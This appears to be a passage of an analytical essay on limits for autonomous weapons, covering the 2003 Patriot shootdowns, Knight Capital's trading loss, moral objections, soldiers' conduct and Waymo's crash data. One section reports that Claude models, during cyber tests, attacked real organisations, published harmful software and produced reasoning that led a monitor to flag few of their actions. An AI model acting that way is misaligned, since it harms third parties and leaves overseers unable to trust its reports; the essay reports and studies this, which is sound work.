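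Scharre infers that a person who approves each engagement adds slack, because a failure in one engagement cannot carry directly over into the next. However, *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, argues that teams of people and machines would not be enough to prevent accidents, partly because more automation can leave the person struggling to work out what the machine is doing. The operators at Three Mile Island had time to act, but they did not know what was wrong, and some of their actions were mistaken.

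Perrow's theory predicts that accidents will happen eventually but not how often, so policymakers cannot use it to judge whether a particular weapon is too dangerous to deploy. Perrow thought people should accept the risk of some systems prone to such accidents, redesign others and abandon the rest, depending on how much harm they could do and what the alternatives would cost.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

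Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft 11 days apart during the invasion of Iraq. The batteries could run in semi-automatic mode, in which an operator has to approve each launch, or in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it.

The first aircraft shot down was a British Tornado, on 22 March according to FlightGlobal. The Patriots in Iraq had no orders to shoot down aircraft, but they could defend themselves against missiles that home in on radar, and the software classified the Tornado as one of these. Military aircraft carry a transponder that identifies them as friendly by answering a coded radio signal. This second safeguard should have caught the mistake, but the Patriot received no valid answer. The Patriot's crew then had to approve the launch, and they did. The missile killed Kevin Main and David Williams, according to MIT Technology Review's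 *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), which also names the pilot killed in the second shootdown.

American investigators disagreed about the identification failure. U.S. Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado and found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the identification system as a whole had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. If the board is right, the fault was not confined to the Tornado, and every friendly aircraft over Iraq was at some risk from it.

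After the Tornado, commanders left the Patriots in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but added a pause by keeping the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, explains how this failed on 2 April. Interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Investigators never established why it hit that aircraft, though its seeker may have locked on to the jet when it found no ballistic missile.

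The Patriots' error rate differs greatly depending on whether one counts engagements or friendly flights. Of their 11 engagements, nine were against real ballistic missiles and two (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very low rate of false alarms produces a large share of false targets. The board judged the missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused any damage or deaths.

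Scharre argues that human control kept these accidents from becoming a much larger disaster, and that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down far more aircraft. This is plausible, since by his account a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 the day after the Tornado's loss, and the F-16's pilot destroyed the radar. But two shootdowns in a month, with about 60 batteries in the field, could also mean that the faults seldom led to a launch. Stronger evidence for his argument is that commanders changed the procedure within days, which they could do because they knew about the first shootdown and could reach every battery.

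### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest American stock-trading firms, lost more than $460 million because a technician had failed to update one computer. The SEC, the American stock-market regulator, describes what led to the loss in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left its code on the company's servers. In 2005 programmers moved the part of the code that signaled to Power Peg when it had bought or sold enough shares, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.

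In July 2012 Knight installed new software on eight servers. A technician missed one of them, and the company had no rule requiring a colleague to check the work. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old program called Power Peg. On the seven updated servers this setting started the new program, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should.

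Between about 8:01 and 9:30, when the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, Power Peg processed 212 customer orders and sent out millions of its own. Within 45 minutes Knight had made 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second, and bought or sold more than 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and had sold another $3.15 billion of stock that it did not own. Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

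Senior staff saw the positions building up soon after the market opened. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. This activated Power Peg on those servers too, so the attempted repair spread the fault from one server to all eight. The loss exceeded the company's $365 million in assets, and Knight survived only because investors put in new money. The SEC (2013) later fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a rule requiring such firms to control the risks of their market access.

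Most fighting is slower than trading, but the extra time helps only if people know what is wrong and have a tested way of stopping it. Bradford Tousley, an official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told Scharre that a hypersonic weapon might take 20 minutes to travel 700 miles, so people would have time to react. He made exceptions for electronic warfare and cyberattacks. But Knight's staff had 45 minutes and direct access to the machines, and they made the problem worse.

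An automatic safeguard can also provide the pause. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by nearly 10 per cent within minutes as automated traders reacted to one another. A safeguard at a Chicago exchange then halted trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Knight could have had a similar safeguard if it had connected its $2 million limit to its order system. War is harder to interrupt this way because no central body like an exchange can halt both sides.

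### Errors and repairs that spread

Scharre draws too sharp a contrast between varied human mistakes and identical machine mistakes, because soldiers share training, orders and intelligence. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened Patriot operators' ability to keep track of aircraft. This probably affected many crews at once. Hawley told Scharre that a different person in the same situation might have decided differently, but also writes that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. If so, another crew might well have fired too.

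The formula applies to people as well as machines. Even a correlation of 0.01 between soldiers' errors triples the standard deviation, from about 3 to about 10. The case for limiting autonomy therefore has to show that machines' errors are more correlated than soldiers', or that people are better at stopping after the first error, rather than assume that soldiers' mistakes are independent. Identical software in similar conditions probably does make more correlated errors, but Scharre gives no estimate of the correlation for machines or for soldiers.

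Software can also be repaired faster than people can be retrained. An engineer can in principle correct a fault in every copy overnight, whereas an army has to retrain its crews one by one. In practice the correction may arrive too late. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, recounts how a Patriot failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The system's timing became less precise the longer its computer ran without a restart. Specialists had already written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would leave the computers running for so long. Ding uses the case against Perrow, because people understood the fault and could have fixed it. The case also shows that a quick repair depends on someone recognising how much the fault matters. A bad change can also spread as easily as a good one, as happened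 when Knight tried to fix its servers.

Shared human error matters most when the mistake is in an order or a record that people and machines would both follow. Limiting autonomy then helps only if someone can question that order or record. The fact that software is easy to repair matters most when faults are noticed quickly, each one does limited harm, and engineers can fix every copy before its next use. A drone that returns to base after each flight may meet these conditions, and over a long war it could do less total harm than crews who keep repeating a mistake they learned in training.

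Autonomy multiplies a mistake most when an army launches many copies of the same system at once and cannot recall them. If 500 drones with the same fault leave on a six-hour mission without a radio link, engineers who fix the fault in the first hour cannot send the correction to any of them. Human crews might also share a mistaken belief about the target, but a crew that realised its mistake could stop firing and warn the others.

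## Human error, machine misbehaviour and moral objections as grounds for limits

None of the failures described so far required a machine with aims of its own. Knight's servers ran old code, and the Patriot's software applied criteria that people had given it. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems could develop harmful goals and how anyone would find out, but a government can restrict an automated gun that mistakes vans for attackers without settling that dispute. The argument from human error applies even to machines as simple as landmines, which go on killing people for decades because armies lose track of where they laid them.

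Evidence of human error is also easier to collect than evidence of a machine's aims. Investigators can interview a technician who forgot to update a server, but evidence about a machine's aims comes mainly from experiments that researchers interpret differently.

### What a more reliable machine would change

An argument for limits based only on errors gets weaker as errors get rarer. If a government restricts a weapon only because it hits the wrong people, the government should lift the restriction once that happens rarely enough. Supporters of autonomy think some machines already make fewer mistakes than people do.

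However, improving the machine may not be enough. Suppose the automated guns at an army's gates wrongly fire on ten vehicles a year, six because the software misread the camera image and four because a clerk's list was out of date. Perfect software would still leave the four errors caused by the list. Lifting the limit would require the people, records and machines to be reliable together, and engineers can fix only part of that. But those four errors support a limit only if a person at the gate would have caught them, and at Minab nobody caught the error.

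A limit needs another justification if it is to outlast these improvements. One possible reason is that the machine might misbehave even when people give it correct information. Another is that it might be wrong for a machine to decide to kill someone, however accurate the decision.

### Anthropic's test incidents

Machine misbehaviour and human error can be hard to separate because they often occur together. Both contributed to four incidents that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disclosed between July and September 2026. The company reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability, and it added a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An outside company had built all the tests.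 In each one, the model was given a fictional target and told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models often described the real internet as part of a simulation in their written reasoning. By September it had come to think that the models tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they were willing to cause harm to finish a task.

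The change came partly from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through the original record and altered the evidence it saw. If human error had been the whole problem, better information should have stopped the attack. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

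Claude Opus 4.7 responded better to information. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. The instructions didn't list which systems the models could attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. Its failure therefore came largely from incomplete instructions, and a sentence from the people running the test might have prevented it, though the same sentence might not have stopped Mythos 5.

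The models misbehaved, and TechSpot wrote that they "went rogue", but Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if people had kept the tests offline as intended. A more careful model would also have prevented the harm, so it makes little sense to divide the blame between the people and the software.

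People also contributed to the misbehaviour itself. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible and one without. Employees found the version without the exercises more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. But if every flaw in training counts as human error, all machine misbehaviour is human error, and there is no distinction between the two.

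The distinction is still useful because it affects how far people can trust a test. A camera that misreads vans will misread them on the test range and at the gate. But an AI system may behave differently when it concludes that it is in a test. Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking exercise, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Developers cannot tell from these results how often the same models would cause harm in a real system. The earlier calculation of how many flawless trials an army needs also depends on the weapon behaving in use as it did in the trials.

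Unlike a faulty sensor, a misbehaving model can also produce reasoning that misleads its overseer. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring programs on the Mythos 5 record, the program flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half of them.

Anthropic was investigating its own products, though METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to conduct an independent review. The incidents seem rare, since a search of about 481 million records found no others as severe. An equivalent mistake with an armed drone would be to load live ammunition and tell the software it was in an exercise. Limiting how far the drone could fly would then reduce the harm, whether the people or the software were more at fault.

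### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's answer

Months before it disclosed these incidents, Anthropic had cited unreliability as a reason to restrict its models. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

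Amodei gives different reasons for the two refusals. He calls mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", an objection that better technology would not remove. His objection to fully autonomous weapons is about reliability and oversight. He writes that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that the guardrails they need "don't exist today". He says Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable. Anthropic later repeated that allowing this use of current models would endanger American troops and civilians (quoted in TechCentral.ie, 2026). Amodei's reasons would not rule out a fully autonomous weapon that was reliable and properly supervised.

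The refusal also covered fewer weapons than the American definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes weapons that an operator can override. Amodei objects only to weapons that take people out of the loop entirely, and he describes the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine as vital. Anthropic did not object to decision-support systems, the kind of system involved at Minab, and Claude was part of Maven when the Iran war began two days after the statement.

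The Pentagon's public answer was mostly about who should decide. Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the department, accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally and, Fortune (2026) reports, called him a liar with a "God complex". Todd Blanche of the Justice Department later wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. *Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that emails released by a court show the two sides were fighting over guardrails, not access.

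The Pentagon has a reasonable point, since voters can remove a government but not a supplier. But the authority to use a weapon does not make the weapon reliable. Pentagon policy already permits autonomous weapons that senior officials approve, so a promise to use Claude only within the law would not have answered Amodei's concern.

In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws and cancelled its contracts with the company. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority also argued from the risk of error, but error caused by safeguards, citing the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down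 unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's tools and moved to other models, as Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in October. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

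The test incidents partly support Amodei's claim about reliability, because a model that misjudges for hours whether its surroundings are real should not control a weapon. But Amodei was writing about the most capable general-purpose models. The drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia carried a small computer trained to recognise particular kinds of target, and Claude's reliability is weak evidence of how reliable such a drone is.

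### Dignity and the decision to kill

Amodei does not object to a machine killing people if it does so accurately, but many opponents of autonomous weapons do. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, raised the objection before the Human Rights Council in 2013. On this view, a decision to kill is so serious that only someone who understands death and could choose mercy should make it. Software that matches a person to a target profile can do neither, so using it to decide treats the person as an object to be sorted. These opponents consider that wrong even if the target is lawful and nobody else is hurt.

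The best reply to the dignity objection is that war already kills many people whom nobody has considered as individuals. A gunner who shells a wood full of enemy soldiers does not know who they are and cannot spare any one of them. If their deaths violate human dignity, the objection applies to artillery as well. If they do not, because a commander decided to shell the wood, the same defence covers an autonomous weapon that a commander decided to release. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist who later worked on the Pentagon's autonomy policy, made a similar point in 2016.

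Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the gunner's commander at least chose that wood, whereas nobody chose the particular person the autonomous weapon killed. This answer works well against a weapon that searches a town for individual people, but hardly at all against one that shoots down missiles. If the machine would kill fewer bystanders than soldiers would, someone who forbids it for the sake of dignity also has to accept the extra deaths, and supporters of the argument rarely say how many they would accept.

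The dignity objection also applies to decision-support systems. The number of targets on the first day of the Iran war left little time to think about any one person. Officers approved the strike on the school at Minab, but if they believed the building was still a naval facility, nobody considered the children. Anyone who thinks dignity requires real deliberation should also object to hurried human approval.

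### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the responsibility gap argument in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then imagines a war crime committed by a weapon that learns and makes its own choices. Blaming the programmers seems unfair if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose the target and could not have predicted it. The machine chose the target, but punishing it would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is unethical because nobody can fairly be held responsible for what it does.

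One reply is that the commander can be held responsible for taking the risk. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park is responsible if it bites someone, even though they didn't choose the victim. Sparrow thinks this reply is unfair to the commander because no one controls the weapon's choices. But the commander knew that and could have used a different weapon.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller raised a deeper objection in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), arguing that people already accept some harm for which nobody is to blame. Engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard, knowing that a small risk of collapse remains, and if it collapses, nobody may be to blame. Simpson and Müller judge such risks by whether the standard is strict enough and distributes the risk fairly. If they are right, the responsibility gap does not support a permanent ban, and the discussion returns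 to how often the weapon makes mistakes.

The responsibility gap is also narrower than it first appears. In Sparrow's case nobody involved has done anything wrong, whereas the argument from human error concerns cases in which somebody has. At Knight, investigators could trace the failure to both a technician and the company. Many people may still each have made a small mistake, so that none of them seems to deserve blame for the whole disaster. Human approval does not remove this difficulty, since many people also had a part in the strike at Minab.

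### The moral crumple zone

An inquiry that needs someone to blame may choose whoever was closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company that made it. One of her examples is the Three Mile Island accident, after which the operators received much of the blame, although the information they had in the control room was misleading.

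A later accident supports her idea but also shows its limits. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during self-driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. But the driver had been looking at a phone instead of the road, and so deserved at least some of the blame.

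Legislators could also solve the problem of unfair blame by changing who is liable. They could make manufacturers pay for crashes without restricting what their cars do. Elish's argument also counts against token oversight as much as against autonomy. If an army worried about the responsibility gap gives an officer at a screen two seconds to stop each shot, it has someone to hold responsible, but that person has very little control. Her argument supports giving the officer enough time and information to intervene, or else holding the army and the manufacturer responsible.

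The crumple zone and responsibility gap objections both depend at least partly on error rates. Fewer mistaken attacks would mean fewer occasions for unfair blame, though each remaining case would be just as unfair. Of these objections, only the one from dignity applies in full to a weapon that never hits the wrong target.

### A survey of nine countries

The moral objections would matter politically even if philosophers could answer all of them, because governments have to take account of what voters will accept. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people about military AI, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five members of the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). The polling company Ipsos collected the answers in January 2026, before the Iran war and before Anthropic's refusal became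 public. Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The researchers chose the uses to vary in how lethal they were and how much they left to the machine:

| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Finding supply routes in satellite images | Finding possible targets for air strikes |
| Person in the loop | Recommending evacuation routes | Suggesting attacks during combat |
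| Autonomous | Drones that disrupt enemy communications | A defence system that destroys enemy units by itself |

In all nine countries, respondents rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones. Support also fell as the machine's role grew, and it fell more for lethal uses. The autonomous defence system had the lowest average rating in every country, but that rating was below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. On average, respondents in most of these countries therefore mildly favoured a machine that kills without human intervention, at least in defence.

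People's general views on AI predicted their answers better than moral principle did. Jungherr and colleagues asked separately whether respondents thought it morally unacceptable for machines to make life-and-death decisions without human control. Respondents who held this view were no less supportive of the six uses taken together. They were less supportive of the autonomous defence system, but the belief that AI benefits society predicted ratings of that system about four times as strongly. The moral objection seems to be real but limited to weapons that can kill without human control. Opposition to such weapons may therefore not extend to software like Maven, which resembles the first two lethal uses in the table.

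The survey separates lethality from autonomy only roughly. It uses one example for each combination of the two, and the examples differ in other ways, so people may have disliked something else about the defence system. The researchers also expect that people would have stronger moral objections to a weapon sent out to attack than to one used for defence.

The results are less informative about human error. People who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. But the risk questions covered unemployment, loss of control, the manipulation of voters and threats to humanity, and did not mention mistaken attacks. The survey also gave no error rate for any of the six uses. Some respondents who rejected the autonomous system may have thought it wrong in principle, while others may have assumed that it would hit the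 wrong people. Earlier research by Horowitz and Sarah Maxey, which Jungherr and colleagues cite, found both kinds of opposition, and only the second kind should fade if the weapons become more accurate.

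## Human fallibility as a reason for more autonomy

Soldiers also kill the wrong people, sometimes by mistake and sometimes on purpose. Supporters of autonomy conclude that keeping people in charge of weapons may be the more dangerous option. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued this in 2010 in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He thinks robots could eventually obey the laws of war more often than soldiers do, and so kill fewer civilians, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly.

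### Arkin's argument

Arkin's best reason is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who sees a man reach into his coat may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait to see what the man takes out, because if it is a gun, the army risks only a machine. Arkin adds that robots need not feel anger and could carry better sensors and combine more information than a soldier can. He also hopes soldiers would commit fewer abuses if a robot beside them recorded what they did.

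Arkin also cites "scenario fulfilment", the habit of fitting new information to a story one already believes. He thinks it contributed to the *Vincennes* crew's mistake about the airliner in 1988, and writes that robots need not share this weakness. But some AI systems do seem to have it. Mythos 5, for example, dismissed evidence that the systems it was attacking were real.

People can also write self-preservation into a machine's rules. The Patriot software that mistook a British jet for a missile in 2003 could not feel fear, but people had given the battery permission to protect itself. An army that is short of expensive robots might give them similar permission. Arkin's best reason therefore depends on commanders being willing to lose robots.

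### The evidence on soldiers' conduct

Arkin's main evidence for how soldiers behave is a survey that the U.S. Army's medical service carried out in Iraq in 2006. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians by damaging property unnecessarily or by hitting or kicking someone. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 per cent of the troops thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating someone.

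The survey suggests that some troops acted on such thoughts, although an official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that troops who had them did not. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports that 77 of the 1,320 soldiers admitted hitting or kicking a noncombatant without need, and 173 admitted destroying or damaging property.

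These answers are good evidence of misconduct but weak evidence of error. The survey did not measure how often troops shot someone they had mistaken for an enemy, and an army would need that figure to compare them with an autonomous weapon. Much of the misconduct also happened when troops dealt with civilians face to face. A drone would not kick a civilian, but the army would still send soldiers to search houses because a drone could not do that.

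Soldiers' conduct can also improve. After a similar survey in 2007, one American division in Iraq held 60- to 90-minute training sessions where officers discussed film clips with their troops, including a scene from *Platoon* in which soldiers attack villagers. Warner and colleagues surveyed 397 soldiers of one brigade before the training and 421 about three months after it. The share who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and some soldiers may simply have learned which answers their officers wanted. Even so, the results are some evidence that an army can expect better behaviour than that of soldiers in 2006.

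Arkin also lists soldiers' reluctance to shoot among their failings. He cites the American military writer S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed that only 15 per cent of the infantrymen he interviewed during the Second World War had fired at the enemy in battle. Historians have since questioned whether Marshall had evidence for that figure. If he was right, the finding weakens Arkin's argument, because a soldier who does not shoot kills no civilians. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) raises the related worry that even a law-abiding machine could conflict with the humanitarian spirit of the law. For instance, the law permits a soldier to kill a sleeping enemy, but some soldiers would choose not to. The paper takes no position on whether machines can outperform soldiers.

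### Heller's critique of the ideal soldier

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, thinks clearly and controls his emotions. He draws on psychology to argue that no such soldier exists, least of all in combat.

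Heller takes an example that Human Rights Watch had used against autonomous weapons, in which a soldier meets children playing with toy guns and their frightened mother. To spare the children, the soldier has to recognise the mother's expression as fear and not anger, see that the boys are playing, infer that they are not taking part in the fighting, and lower his weapon before he fires by reflex. If he had an independent 90% chance of getting each step right, he would get all four right only about two times in three. Heller then makes the scene more realistic by making the soldier a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently watched a friend die, and by making the boys 15. He argues that even if people can make the right decision, they will not necessarily do so.

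Heller supports this with experiments in which people had to decide quickly whether to shoot a man holding either a gun or a harmless object. In a 2002 study by Joshua Correll and colleagues, participants mistakenly shot Black men more often than white men. In a 2010 study, American military cadets more often mistook tools for weapons after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.

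Heller describes Correll's participants as police officers, but they were students and other civilians. Correll's team did test officers in a later study, published in 2007. The officers were more accurate than civilians and needed no less certainty to shoot a Black man than a white one, although race still affected how quickly they responded. This weakens Heller's claim that training people out of such biases for dangerous situations is almost impossible, though a laboratory is much calmer than a battle.

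Heller also argues that the laws of war depend mostly on things a camera can detect. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking, and a soldier who wants to surrender has to show it by raising his hands or waving a white flag. Heller accepts that some cases, including the one with the toy guns, require an understanding of people that machines lack.

### The reply from Schwarz and Renic

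Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who study the ethics of war and belong to a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, reply that Heller has replaced an ideal human with an ideal machine. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), they trace some of his figures to their sources. An accuracy rate of 94.78 per cent for recognising objects came from a technology company's own material. Another, of nearly 95 per cent for detecting weapons, came from a promotional video for a product designed to find concealed guns in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure shows how well a machine would recognise weapons in combat.

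Schwarz and Renic also cite an American targeting system that let officers approve as many as 80 targets an hour. Because it is a decision-support system, it shows how hurried human approval can become, but not how accurate an autonomous weapon would be. The example arguably supports Heller's argument, since the officers contributed very little judgement.

These critics object more fundamentally to comparing humans and machines by how many errors they make. They argue that the laws of war assume an agent who understands what killing means, which an error count doesn't measure. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) asks whether they would still reject a machine that killed fewer civilians. They can consistently say yes if they object on grounds of dignity, but not if they object only to mistakes.

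Heller also concedes that companies exaggerate and that armies must not rely on their claims. He writes that a state should use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the state proves that the weapon can comply with the laws of war at least as well as soldiers can. He expects machines to meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but possibly not for decades, "and perhaps never," in close fighting in cities.

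Heller's point that critics should compare machines with real soldiers still holds, as does Schwarz and Renic's demand that he use real machines in the comparison. But both sides have too little evidence to make it. *Beyond the Ban* (Trabucco and Heller, 2022) describes systematic comparison of autonomous weapons and soldiers as "completely absent" from the debate. The legal scholar Marta Bo, whom Heller quotes, objects that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking too. Heller answers that psychologists have studied decisions under stress and that armies know how accurately soldiers shoot. But shooting accuracy doesn't measure how often soldiers aim at the wrong person.

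If a state must prove that its weapon is at least as good as its soldiers, and nobody has the figures to prove it, Heller's own rule would for now forbid using most autonomous weapons near civilians. A supporter of the argument from human error could accept that rule without agreeing with Heller about the future.

The former Heritage Foundation executive Kim Holmes makes a simpler case against restriction. In January 2015 an American drone strike killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto, because the CIA did not know they were there. Holmes (2015), in *We Shouldn’t Be So Worried About Killer Robots*, concludes that people will keep making such mistakes whatever governments ban. This is true, but a ban could still be worthwhile if it made mistakes rarer.

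### Ramos's decision in Khost

Ray Ramos has made a mistake of the kind Heller describes, and he still wants people to decide. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, eastern Afghanistan. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) writes that they were 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight, had already taken casualties and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and getting closer. His snipers reported enemy movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

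Ramos's three sources agreed, but they may not have been independent. Men who know the enemy is approaching expect any movement they see to be the enemy, another example of scenario fulfilment. None of the three sources would have shown him where the other Rangers were. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome.

But he would not let the software decide to fire. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little they could misidentify. He argues that the difficulty in close combat on the ground is judgement, and that more data will not solve it. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers infer the child's intent from context, while a computer compares pixels with statistical patterns.

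The shooting is weak support for this conclusion, because a trained officer used his judgement and it failed. Arkin could use the same story as an example of what exhaustion does to people. Ramos's description of pixels and patterns explains how the software works but not how often it would be wrong. His experience better supports his narrower proposal that software should warn an officer, who would then decide, since the officer had no warning that day.

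Ramos and Heller disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both think autonomy is most promising in the air and at sea and least promising among civilians. Ramos thinks the limit in close combat is permanent, while Heller thinks it may last only until the machines improve.

### Driverless cars

The best large-scale evidence that a machine acting alone can make fewer serious mistakes than people comes from driving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crash rate with that of people driving passenger vehicles in the same cities. The human rate comes from police reports and mileage data, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most.

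| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | about 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | about 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | about 77–85% |

The intervals in the table are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes and assume the benchmark is exact, so they account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. The first interval is the widest because Waymo had only about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark.

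Unreported crashes could distort the comparison. Waymo has to report every crash that allegedly injures someone, but people do not always call the police. Waymo therefore raises the benchmark for injuries, assuming that 32 per cent of such crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo does not correct the benchmark for serious injuries, which probably makes that comparison less favourable to its cars.

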